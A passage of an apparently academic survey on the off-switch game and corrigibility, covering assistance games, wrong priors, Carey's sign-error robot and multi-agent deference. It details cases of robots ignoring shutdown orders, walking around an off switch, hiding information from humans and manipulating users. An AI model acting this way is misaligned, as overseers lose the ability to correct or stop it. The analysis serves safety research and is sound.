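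The Arbital entry agrees about this case. If people could write a learning rule that reliably made T match what they want, they could let the machine improve itself as fast as it could. But they want a switch because they aren't sure they have written such a rule. The people at the switch can't use the machine's confidence to tell whether it has learned the right target, because it would be equally confident if it had learned the wrong one. According to Yudkowsky, a perfect rule would produce a machine that needs no correction, but if the designers left out one line of code, the machine wouldn't let them add it.

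Russell also argued that the machine's utility function need not be exactly right. If it were slightly wrong and people still got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably be much better off than without the machine's help. That is true, but it measures the error by how much value people lose. Two utility functions can agree about almost every outcome and still have very different best outcomes if one leaves out something people can't do without. Some errors are harmless, though. The Arbital entry lists several cases in which a difference need not lead to conflict, for example if both functions have the same best outcome, or if the machine would lose more by fighting than it would gain.

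Learning what Alice values also doesn't remove the machine's uncertainty about facts. Each new plan could raise questions that she can answer and the machine can't, giving it new reasons to ask her. For a system that knows far more than any person, such questions would be rare, and it could often get the answers without giving anyone control of its switch.

### Does the objection apply to every agent with goals?

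The argument for the sixth option makes little use of assistance games. An agent that maximizes expected utility will generally prefer to learn first and then choose, whatever its goal. Russell remarked that the example seemed only to restate that an AI with a fixed, known utility function won't want to be switched off. If he is right, it is unfair to treat the problem as a defect specific to machines that learn what people want.

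This defends assistance games against the charge that they make matters worse, but it doesn't restore the advantage that uncertainty was supposed to give them over a fixed objective, which is what the Arbital entry disputed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but acknowledges that its argument assumes the agent regards the goal as settled. It calls uncertainty about the objective the strongest available reply to its argument, provided the uncertainty is well calibrated and the agent sees people's interventions as sufficiently rational. The robot in the early rows of the table of observations meets these conditions, but they don't establish how long it will stay in those rows.

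According to the entry, an agent that had learned everything it could would go on deferring only if it believed that its own conclusions about its target will be wrong however it reaches them, that people would do better, and that their attempt to shut it down is evidence of this. Ordinary Bayesian agents don't reason this way, because they take any evidence of error into account and then trust the result. The entry's closest comparison is the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the wrong one. The entry suggests this kind of reasoning only as a direction for research.

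### The premise in dispute

Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a machine certain of the wrong utility function would not want to be switched off, and that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than a full description of them. Russell had compared writing such a rule to writing an algorithm for square roots, which is progress over trying to guess the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky replied that the rule might be progress towards a machine that wants the right things, but not towards one that accepts shutdown if it wants the wrong things.

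Alexander declined to judge between them, but thought the main question was whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. If it can't, it will stop deferring only because it has learned what people want, and Russell's replies succeed. If it can, it will stop deferring just as readily when it is wrong, and people won't be able to switch it off even though they built the switch for that situation.

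Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people can now state would settle far from human values. Russell thinks that a sufficiently weak prior would let the machine keep moving towards the truth. The theorem on free information doesn't show who is right, because it measures the value of learning by the machine's own prior. Milli and colleagues' long-run result doesn't either, because it assumes that the robot's estimate converges on the true θ. Neither result shows what happens if the truth is missing from the prior or the robot misunderstands the evidence.

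## A wrong prior or a wrong reward model, from 2017

The robot calculates its incentive to defer, Δ, from its own beliefs about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that those beliefs were correct and left the study of wrong models to future work. Even with a rational human, their Theorem 1 guarantees a positive incentive only if the prior leaves some chance that the robot's action is beneficial and some chance that it is harmful.

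### A prior without bad outcomes

Suppose Rob, the assistant in Neth's hotel example, has a uniform prior for U between 0 and 100 and thinks that Alice's answers are wrong 1% of the time. He calculates that booking is worth 50 and asking is worth 49.5, so Δ is −0.5 (it would be 0 if he thought she never erred) and he books without asking. Now suppose his prior is wrong, and U for hotels like this one is actually uniform between −40 and 60. Booking is then worth only 10 on average, while asking would be worth 17.74. Rob thinks Alice is better off by 0.5 on average if he doesn't ask, but she is actually worse off by 7.74. Even if the worst hotels were worth −1,000 to her, he would still calculate Δ as −0.5, because he considers only the values of U that his prior allows.

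The *support* of a prior is the set of values to which it gives a probability above zero. Evidence can't add a value to the support, because Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a number that measures how well that value predicts the evidence, and zero times any number is zero. But evidence can raise a small probability. Suppose Rob gives a 99% chance to +50 and a 1% chance to −40, and Alice's mistakes are independent. One refusal raises the probability of −40 to 50%, and booking still has an expected value of 5. A second refusal raises it to 99%, and Rob decides not to book. If he had started with 0% instead of 1%, he would treat even a hundred refusals as mistakes.

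The same limit applies to the robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac designed to read people's moves as deliberate signals. Even a rational human can't correct that robot if its prior assigns her true goal a probability of 0.

If Rob is also estimating how reliable Alice is, he will put her refusals down to carelessness, because he has ruled out the true explanation. He then gives less weight to what she tells him about other hotels.

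### A sign error in the reward model

A robot can have a correct prior over a parameter and still be wrong about how that parameter determines rewards. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a game based on the supervision model of Milli and colleagues, in which a human gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. The human's preferences depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She knows θ and the robot doesn't. The robot also has a *reward model*, a formula that turns θ into a value for each action. The true value of the risky action is 2 − 52θ, but with probability 0.1 the robot's formula is 2 + 52θ instead. The robot doesn't know that this error is possible.

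| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value with the sign error | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

A robot with the right formula obeys the human, because it infers from an order to take the safe action that θ is probably 1. With the faulty formula, the robot calculates that the risky action is better at either value of θ, so no order can change its choice. The risky action is in fact better if θ is 0, but if θ is 1, the human loses 50.

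The bad combination has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The expected value is therefore negative whatever orders the human gives, and the best she can achieve is −1.05. If the error has probability q instead of 0.1, her best orders give an expected value of 1.5 − 25.5q, which is negative once q exceeds about 6%.

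Carey then added a shutdown action, worth 0, which becomes available once the robot has set out towards the risky action. This makes no difference, because the faulty robot treats an order to shut down only as evidence about θ, and its formula rates the risky action above shutdown at both values of θ.

Relative to shutdown, the true U is +2 or −50, and a robot that knew these two possibilities would have good reason to defer. The sign error changes the values to +2 and +54, so the robot's prior for U contains no harmful outcomes, even though its uncertainty about θ is correct. Making it more uncertain about θ wouldn't help, because 2 + 52θ is positive for every θ ≥ 0.

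Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that simply obeys. As Carey pointed out, their proof assumes that the robot has the right posterior over θ, and a robot with the wrong formula won't reach that posterior however many orders it hears.

### Overriding the robot

Carey's remedy is to hard-code the response to a shutdown order, so that the robot carries it out without weighing it. The human can now order the safe action first and shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe action, worth 1. A faulty one sets off towards the risky action and shuts down on the way, for 0. The game is then worth

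0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

She can do better by giving these orders only when θ is 1 and letting the robot take the risky action when θ is 0. This raises the value to 1.45. If the error probability is q, the best orders are now worth 1.5 − 0.5q, which is positive even if every robot has the bug.

The override fails if the robot can reach the risky action without passing the button. In Carey's next game, it can do so without penalty. The robot assumes that the human gives a random order in under 1% of cases, so passing the button carries a slight risk of an accidental shutdown, which would lose 2 or 54 by the faulty formula. The robot therefore goes round the button, the loss of 50 returns, and once again the game can't have a positive value, whatever the human orders.

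Designers could try to stop this by changing the robot's reward for shutting down. Carey (2018), the conference version of the paper, works through two attempts. The first gives the robot a reward of 100 for shutting down. The faulty robot then shuts down, but so does the working one, and the game is worth nothing. The second uses a simple form of Armstrong's indifference method, which rewards the robot for shutting down with whatever it would expect to get from carrying on once it had reached the button. A tiny difference in reward then decides the result. If the robot loses 0.01 by going round the button, the faulty robot walks up to it and shuts down when ordered. If it gains 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse parts of the switch, it avoids the button and the human loses 50.

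Carey chose the error and its probability to make the point, so these games show that such failures can happen, but not how often they would.

### Missing and surplus features

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues had already looked at less drastic errors, using their simulated robot that learns from orders. They set the human's β to 2 and drew both her weights and the feature values of each action from a standard normal distribution. They then gave the robot either fewer features than the human's reward depended on or extra, irrelevant ones.

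A robot with missing features obeyed less often than it would have with the right model. Its autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a blindly obedient machine. Milli and colleagues called this "rebellion regret". The robot probably disobeyed more because an order that depends on a feature it lacks looks like a mistake. If Rob knows about price and location but has no concept of noise, Alice's refusals of noisy hotels will seem arbitrary to him.

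Surplus features, by contrast, made the robot follow more orders, because they gave it more ways to make sense of them. It still earned a positive advantage and eventually reached the maximum, because the true weights were among those it could learn. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended erring on the side of a more complex model.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" uses a theorem rather than a simulation to show what happens when the robot misjudges how rational the human is. A noisily rational person's choices depend only on her weights divided by the noise level β, so her orders can't distinguish strong preferences with high noise from weak preferences with low noise. If the robot assumes a β of 4 when the truth is 2, its maximum-likelihood estimate of every weight doubles. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which action is best, so the robot behaves exactly as it would have with the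 right β.

The theoretically optimal robot, which uses the posterior mean, lacks this protection. Its prior includes assumptions about the size of the weights, so β determines how heavily her orders count against that prior. A robot that overestimates her rationality relies on her orders too much, and one that underestimates it relies on them too little. The result for the maximum-likelihood robot covers only mistakes about the amount of noise, not cases where people err in some other pattern, and Milli and colleagues acknowledged that humans are not truly noisily rational.

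### Can a robot notice that its model is wrong?

The same paper proposes a check for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in the simulation. For each order, it works out whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to do the same thing. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always agree with a single order. If the robot often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying permanently. With missing features, this robot did better than one without the check, and with the right features it did just as well.

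Carey described a robot that would pass the check and still fail. The human repeatedly chooses a better action over a worse one, but a programming error makes the robot treat the two as one action, which it always performs in the worse way. The robot predicts her choices perfectly, concludes that its model is sound, and takes over. If the better action were shutting down, this robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders.

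Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tried a more general test on a robot arm. They observed that methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. Their robot estimates the human's objective together with how well that objective explains her behavior. In one test, the arm had to learn how to move a cup, using a model that covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a demonstration aimed at keeping the cup near the table, it settled on the right objective with high confidence. It then saw a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body, a feature missing from its model. Its belief spread over all the objectives it could represent, with the lowest available confidence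 in each.

Once a robot notices the problem, it has to decide how to respond. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask for clarification. They suggest that it may be appropriate for a robot carrying out a task with occasional corrections to dismiss the ones it can't explain and carry on. That is sensible when the correction was an accidental nudge, but if the person was trying to stop the robot for a reason its model omits, the robot dismisses the correction that matters most.

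They also warn that a robot can mistake a gap in its model for slight noise in the human's behaviour, particularly when the model is rich enough to explain most inputs fairly well. This qualifies the advice to add features. A richer model is less likely to omit what the human cares about, but any omission is harder to detect.

### Too much uncertainty

Designers worried about overconfidence might make the robot as uncertain as they can. "The Off-Switch Game" (2016) considers a designer who programs a robot for a customer they haven't met. The designer knows from market research how U varies across customers, and each robot also receives a noisy observation of its own customer's U. The designer could program the robot to overestimate the noise in this observation, which would keep the robot's posterior wide.

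Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the robot's incentive to defer and its value to customers against its standard deviation for U. As the standard deviation increases, the incentive to defer keeps growing, but the value to customers rises only until the robot's uncertainty matches the true posterior, then falls.

Extra uncertainty does no harm with a single action and a rational human, but it does if she can make mistakes. For example, if the human is noisily rational with a β of 1, and the robot's true posterior for U has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, deferring to her loses 0.125 on average, so the robot should act alone. If its designers make it believe the standard deviation is 2, it calculates an incentive to defer of +0.210, defers, and loses 0.125 on average. In the reverse case, where the true standard deviation is 2 and the robot believes it is 1, it acts alone and misses an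 average gain of 0.210.

Extra uncertainty does more harm if the robot has several options, because it has to choose which one to propose. Suppose the utility of each option follows a standard normal distribution, the human is rational, and the robot has evidence that reveals every utility. A robot that uses this evidence proposes the best option, while one that treats it as pure noise has no reason to favour any option and proposes one at random.

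| Number of options | Expected utility if the robot uses its evidence | If it ignores its evidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.40 | 1.14 |

A human who can only approve or veto the robot's proposals can't choose a good action that it never proposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trend in their version, where achieving a given strength of incentive meant giving up more value as the number of actions grew. They expected oversight to become harder to secure as an AI system's decisions become more complex. They wrote that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

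This is consistent with the advice of Milli and colleagues to include extra features. Adding a feature widens the prior's support, and the robot can still learn that the feature is irrelevant, whereas exaggerating the noise makes the robot disregard evidence it already has.

Benavoli and colleagues have asked whether designers could use what they know about human utility to choose priors that favour deferring, and left the question to future work. The 2016 calculation implies that such a prior would make the robot less useful wherever it departed from the truth. Some designers might accept that loss, since asking too often wastes only some of the robot's value, while a robot that never asks may do damage nobody can stop.

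### What the switch is for

One reply to Carey is that any method fails if someone implements it wrongly. A bug in one robot is hardly evidence against a theorem about correctly specified robots, and the proper response to a sign error is to fix it. This reply is right as a defence of the theorem, and Carey agreed that the 2016 results hold if the prior and the reward model contain no errors.

Carey answers that people want an off switch for the case in which all other assurances have failed, including the case where the robot has already ignored its operators' instructions. A switch that works only if the prior, the reward model and the robot's way of classifying actions are all free of critical errors is unavailable in that case. Such errors are plausible, because exact Bayesian reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable. Designers will have to rely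 on many approximations, each of which could introduce a mistake.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that an AI system with a partly learned goal often has a reason to avoid further changes to that goal. The system may therefore resist correction during training, when its goal is most likely to be wrong.

Carey conceded that some part of the system has to work for any switch to work, so the disagreement is over how much. Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module that could override everything else and whose code people could rigorously verify. Carey also wanted the rest of the system to have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's prior and reward model were wrong. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2017 announcement of Carey's work, also called for additional lines of defence even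 when a machine learns its utility function. But the robot that walks round its button shows how hard Carey's requirement is to meet, because verifying the module doesn't change the incentives of the system around it.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reported that no algorithm yet gave systems an incentive to accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples. They proposed making obedience a constraint instead of hoping that it would follow from uncertainty. Their agent may pursue any reward, provided that it meets three conditions:

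- It always shuts down when the human asks.
- It ensures that she asks whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it.
- It never puts itself in a position where shutting it down would be expected to leave her worse off than a neutral baseline.

The third condition prevents an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. An agent that meets all three is guaranteed to have non-negative expected utility for the human. The first condition does not refer to her values, but the agent must understand what counts as shutting down, which is far from obvious if it runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other agents. The second and third refer to her true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledged that anyone who could write down that function would need a switch much less, and they suggested approximating the conditions, for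 example by favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also separates deference from the task. Its agent has five utility components in strict order of priority, with deference first and the task reward last. A sign error in the task reward, like the one in Carey's game, could therefore never outweigh deference. The same error in the deference component would still make the agent resist its off switch.

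## Costs, repeated play, private information and several agents, 2022 to 2026

In the 2016 game, the robot loses nothing by asking, it makes a single decision, the human knows everything the robot knows, and no other machine is involved. If any of these conditions fails, even a robot with a correct prior and a sound reward model can have reason not to defer.

### When asking has a price

Asking the human takes up her time, and the robot may have to stand idle until she answers. If asking lowers the payoff by c, the robot defers only when its incentive to defer, Δ, is greater than c.

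For a confident robot, even a very small cost can exceed Δ. Suppose the robot's prior for the time an action will save the human is normal, with a mean of eight hours. If the human is rational, each value of Δ, converted into time, is the longest a question can take before the robot does better by acting without asking.

| Standard deviation of the saving | Chance that the action costs her time instead | Longest worthwhile question |
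|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 16% | 40 minutes |
| 4 hours | 2.3% | 2 minutes |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | 0.13% | 4 seconds |

The hotel example has a similar threshold. Rob's prior is uniform over a range of width 100, with a length b below 0, so his incentive to ask is b²/200. If asking costs Alice 1, he asks only if b is above about 14, which corresponds to a 14% chance that she would dislike the hotel. If Rob were certain what the hotel was worth to her, he would not ask if asking had any cost.

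People want an assistant to skip some questions. A gardening robot that asked before pulling up each weed would be safe, but it would be useless as a helper. If the robot's prior is correct and the human is rational, skipping a question never loses more than c on average, because Δ is exactly what the robot expects to lose through its own mistakes. But a low average loss can still include a small chance of disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 5,000 adds only 0.005 to Δ, so a robot that is otherwise sure of its action won't ask about it if the question costs 0.01. The one-in-a-million estimate also comes from the robot's own prior, which may be wrong.

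### A switch that ends more than one decision

In a one-round game, a robot that switches off gives up only the action it proposed. Suppose Rob books a hotel for Alice every month for a year, and she can only approve his proposal or switch him off for good. In January he proposes a seaside hotel. Alice would dislike it, so she switches him off, as she rationally would in the one-round game. But Rob also knows of a mountain hotel, which he thinks is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to her each month. If he obeys, the rest of the year is worth 0. If he ignores the order, books nothing in January and proposes the mountain hotel in February, she has a ½ chance of approving it for the remaining eleven months. Disobeying is therefore worth ½ × 110 = 55.

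The problem is that Alice cannot refuse one hotel without refusing all of them. If she can also answer "not this one, but stay on", she will do so whenever a later proposal would be worth hearing. Rob can then infer from an order to switch off that nothing he might propose is worth having, so he has no reason to resist the order.

This repair is harder for Alice than the original game, because she now has to judge everything Rob might do in the remaining rounds. People find long plans harder to judge than single actions, and a mistaken shutdown loses more value in a longer game. If Rob expects to be worth 10 a month to Alice for ten years, a 1% chance that she will switch him off by mistake at the start is an expected loss of 12. Rob could make her task easier by asking about one small step at a time, but the number of questions and the burden of asking them would then grow with the number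 of steps.

Rob's disobedience in the hotel example is mild. He won't switch off, but instead of booking the hotel that Alice refused, he does nothing that month and asks again. A robot that skips minor questions to save time may still stop at once when told to. Neither robot is strictly corrigible, but both are very different from one that forces its plan through. This is a reason to treat corrigibility as a matter of degree. How much protection the milder behaviour gives still depends on what the robot believes. Rob holds back in January because he trusts Alice's judgement of the seaside hotel, and he would book it if he thought her refusal was a slip.

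### A human who cannot see what the robot sees

A robot that has read all the code or inspected the whole building may know things its owner doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extended the model to this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They kept the single round, the shared payoff and the free questions, and noted that earlier work had shown that the 2016 results depend on questions being free.

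In their game, chance first picks a state of the world. The human and the robot each receive an observation that may depend on the state, and neither sees the other's. They then have the same moves as in the 2016 game. The state determines U, and in the examples, being switched off is still worth 0. The human is rational in a weaker sense, because she makes the best decision she can with what she knows but may not know U.

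Garber and colleagues looked for the best pair of rules, one for each player, as if the two had agreed on them beforehand. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

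| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

If the robot always defers, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on average on version 2.0, so she agrees. The pair's expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

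Now suppose the robot runs legacy code without asking and defers only on modern code. The human keeps the same rule, refusing on 1.0 and agreeing on 2.0. Legacy code then runs on both systems, for +3 and −1, and modern code runs only on version 2.0, for +5. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of rules.

The reason is that the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, depends on whether the code is legacy or modern. If the code is legacy, running it is worth +1 on average. The human's rule would stop it on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it doesn't, so deferring is worth −½ and Δ is −1.5. For modern code, her rule is right on both versions, and Δ is +2.5. Her rule is sensible on average over the two kinds of code, but the robot knows which kind it has.

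If the robot could tell the human "legacy" or "modern", she would make the right decision in all four states, and always deferring would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But if she could tell the robot her version number, the robot could also get 2 without deferring.

### Who should decide

Both of those arrangements follow from a general result. A player's observation is *redundant* if it adds no information about the state once the other player's observation is known, which makes it a garbling, in the earlier sense, of what the other player sees. Garber and colleagues proved that if the robot's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of rules in which the robot always defers, and that if the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never defers.

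The proof of the first half has three steps.

1. Replace the robot's observation with an exact copy of the human's. This can't lower the best payoff, since the robot could recreate its old observation by adding random errors to the copy.
2. The human now knows exactly what the robot knows, so she can make any decision that the two of them could have made together. Always deferring to her is therefore optimal in the new game.
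3. If the robot always defers, its own observation plays no part in the result. The same rules therefore earn the same payoff in the original game, where they must also be optimal.

The 2016 game is a special case, because its robot observes nothing that the human doesn't already know. The new result is more general, because the human doesn't have to know U, only at least as much about it as the robot does.

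Garber and colleagues showed that a robot can defer less as the human learns more. The second version of the file example has three equally likely systems and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of her version number. If the digit is 1, running either type of code has a negative value on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The robot does best to defer with both types of code, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

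Suppose she can now see the full number. If the robot still defers every time, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0, for an expected payoff of (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. If the robot instead runs type A without asking and defers only on type B, and she keeps the same rule, the payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. Now that she is better informed, it is worth consulting her about type B, but the robot no longer consults her about type A.

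The two players' information determines the sets of states in which they can make the action happen. With the full version number, they can now run the code in every state except the one where running it loses 5, but to do so the robot has to run type A on its own. New information can make a better set available in this way. It never lowers the best payoff, as long as each player's observation improves separately, but the robot may have to defer more or less often to get that payoff.

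Keeping the robot ignorant can backfire for the same reason. In another example, a robot offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer is either a novice or an expert, and the robot sees whether the code has few, some or many bugs.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

A robot that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs defers unless there are many, and the expected payoff is 11/6. If it can't distinguish some bugs from many, it can't identify the case where acting alone is safe, so it acts alone in both. It then defers only when there are few bugs, and the expected payoff falls to 5/3.

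A limited channel between the players can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues constructed a game in which the robot makes one of three observations. It always defers if it can send no message, and it can always defer if it has a separate message for each observation. With only two messages, it should tell the human which of the two rare observations it has made and act alone on the common one. In the published example, always deferring does equally well with two messages, but a small increase in one payoff breaks the tie. Similar games can make deference arbitrarily rare.

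### Reading something into the question

A human who knows the robot's rule can learn something from being asked. In the first file example, she can infer from any question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues found that their results don't depend on such inferences. Even if the human infers nothing from being asked, making her better informed, or the robot worse informed, can reduce deference.

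Such a human can be worse off for knowing more. If the two payoffs for version 1.1 are swapped, type A is worth +3 there and type B is worth −2. The robot should run type A without asking and ask about type B. If she sees only the first digit, she correctly refuses type B on both 1.0 and 1.1, and the expected payoff is 10/6. If she sees the full version number but ignores that being asked means the code is type B, running it on 1.1 looks worth +½ on average. She agrees, loses 2 each time, and the expected payoff falls to 8/6. A robot that foresaw this would have a reason to hide the second digit from her.

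In all these examples, the robot's rule is by definition the one that earns the human the most, so one could argue that the robot is serving her well. Garber and colleagues answered that a payoff function may leave out part of what she cares about, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximize it may be the wrong tradeoff. They also left open how often such games arise outside constructed examples. In practice, someone watching the file deletion also couldn't tell whether the robot ran legacy code without asking because it had checked the code or because it had misread it.

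### When an assistant shuts down at the right time

Carey and Everitt's 2023 paper, which proposed obedience as a constraint, also asked when an ordinary assistance-game agent would shut down without one. Their test is whether it shuts down in every case where, given what the human knows, letting it continue would be worse for her. Carey and Everitt proved that such an agent passes if four conditions hold:

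- It can work out her values from what it has observed.
- Its own decision settles whether it shuts down.
- She never asks it to shut down when continuing would be better.
- It knows everything she has observed, apart from her values, which it has worked out.

The first and last conditions leave the human with no private information, and Garber and colleagues found that the robot never needs to defer in that case. An agent that meets the conditions stops at the right moments because it can predict when stopping is best, and the human's request gives it no new information. The conditions do not guarantee that it would obey if she changed her mind.

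In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, one policy passes the test by manipulating the user into asking for the opposite of what they want and then doing the opposite of what they ask. Another theorem gives conditions under which an agent can pass the test only if it leaves the human able to give the right order and then follows it. The main condition is that, whatever the agent observes, it cannot rule out that the human would be better off if the agent shut down. It is hard for an agent to meet this condition and also know the human's values, as the first list requires.

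They also showed that an assistance-game agent will manipulate a human if it is confident enough about how she will respond. In their example, the human wants one of three options, and the agent can manipulate her before she states her choice. In one model of her behaviour, manipulation shifts her answer by one place, so that someone who wants the first option asks for the second. An agent that is confident of this model manipulates her and corrects for the shift, which earns slightly more than ⅔ if the model is right and −⅔ if it is wrong. Leaving her alone and doing what she asks would earn ⅔ in either case, but the confident agent won't choose that policy because it maximizes expected utility under its own prior.

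### Private knowledge on both sides

In the file example, the robot has private information about its proposal, and the human has private information about her computer. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, made the human's private information her own values and penalized both asking and answering. The game is a *contextual bandit*, a repeated decision problem in which earlier actions don't affect later situations. In each round, the robot either carries out its proposal or asks. The human decides whether to trust the proposal or oversee it, and her decision takes effect only if the robot asks.

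Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf is sound. The operator can't see the readings and thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is faulty. Given her values, a fast grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is faulty. The robot assigns a 50% probability to her having these values and 50% to her having values under which she wouldn't want it to stop even if the shelf were faulty. There is a penalty of 100 for asking and none for overseeing.

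Suppose the shelf is faulty. If the operator takes a question as no evidence about the shelf, she calculates

0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = +49

and lets the robot proceed. The robot can predict this, so a question would waste 100, and it grabs the item without asking. If both sides understood that the robot asks only about faulty shelves, she would stop it at once. Asking would then prevent an expected loss of 0.5 × 840 = 420 for a cost of 100. Averaged over sound and faulty shelves, this arrangement gains 0.3 × (420 − 100) = 96.

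With a shared understanding, the cost threshold applies again, and the robot should ask about a faulty shelf if the chance that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12%, however common faulty shelves are. Without that understanding, she must also put the chance that the shelf is faulty above 430/1,270, or about 34%, before she will step in. Tong calls the cases between the two rules a "slab" of avoidable harm. In these cases, the robot knows of the danger and stopping would help, but the robot has no reason to ask.

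Part of this harm arises because Tong's robot, unlike the robot of 2016, can't withdraw its own proposal. If it could, it would abandon the grab whenever the grab was worth less than 0 on average over the values the operator might have. The example therefore applies best to systems that must choose between going ahead and raising an alarm.

Tong also examined two ways the failure can end over repeated rounds. In the first, the operator learns from accidents. A grab from a faulty shelf topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time, which never happens with a sound shelf, so a single accident proves that the shelf is faulty. When the evidence is less conclusive, the number of rounds she needs is roughly how much her belief must change, in log-odds, divided by the average information from each outcome.

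Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will let it proceed this time. If she knows that it asks only about faulty shelves, she will step in from the next round onwards. This is better than never asking if the chance that she minds is above the 12% threshold divided by γ, the factor that multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. With γ at 0.9, that is about 13%. With either method, the first dangerous grab still goes ahead. Tong did not work out the best way to combine the two.

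### Two robots and one human

A person may supervise several machines whose actions affect one another. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) let each of two agents take one of two ordinary actions or ask the human to choose for it. They called a game corrigible if its only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, was for both agents to ask.

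In some of the games Dable-Heath and colleagues studied, the agents did not know whether their interests conflicted. In these games, they found regions where an agent became more inclined to ask as the human became less rational, which they called counterintuitive. This can't happen with a robot working alone, because the value it gets from deferring only falls as the human makes more mistakes.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, asked whether agents that would each defer alone also defer together. They first proved that a single robot with a normal prior of mean μ and standard deviation σ defers to a noisily rational human exactly when |μ| is at most σ²/2β, where β again measures the human's noise.

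1. The robot would act on its own, so Δ = E[π(U)U] − E[U], which equals −E[U / (1 + exp(U/β))].
2. The fraction 1 / (1 + exp(U/β)) is the same as exp(−U/2β) divided by exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β). Multiplying a bell curve by exp(−U/2β) gives another bell curve of the same width, apart from a positive constant. Its mean is lower by σ²/2β.
3. This leaves the average of U / (exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β)) over the shifted curve. The expression has opposite values at U and −U, so its average is 0 if the shifted mean is 0 and positive if the shifted mean is above 0. Therefore Δ is negative exactly when μ is greater than σ²/2β.

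The threshold for a negative mean follows by symmetry. With σ and β both 1, a robot defers when its mean is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In the game with two agents, each controls one action and can take it, scrap it or wait for the human. The agents and the human all receive the same payoff, but the agents may hold different beliefs about it, and each knows the other's beliefs. If both wait, the human chooses among the four combinations of taking or scrapping each action, and this choice has the same kind of noise as before.

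Agrawal and colleagues proved that if the payoffs of the two actions add up, the agents defer as a group if and only if each would defer alone. A noisily rational human who picks among the four combinations then behaves as if she judged each action separately. Whatever the second agent does adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so it can't change which option is best. The argument extends to any number of agents.

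Their main example of failure is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the payoff is 0.4 times that of the first plus 0.6 times that of the second. Each agent expects +0.48 from its own campaign alone and −0.48 from the other's. The standard deviation is 1 in both cases, and β is 1. Since 0.48 is just below the threshold of 0.5, either agent would wait if the other's campaign were scrapped. The following table shows the expected payoffs for each pair of choices, with the first agent's payoff first in each cell.

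| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
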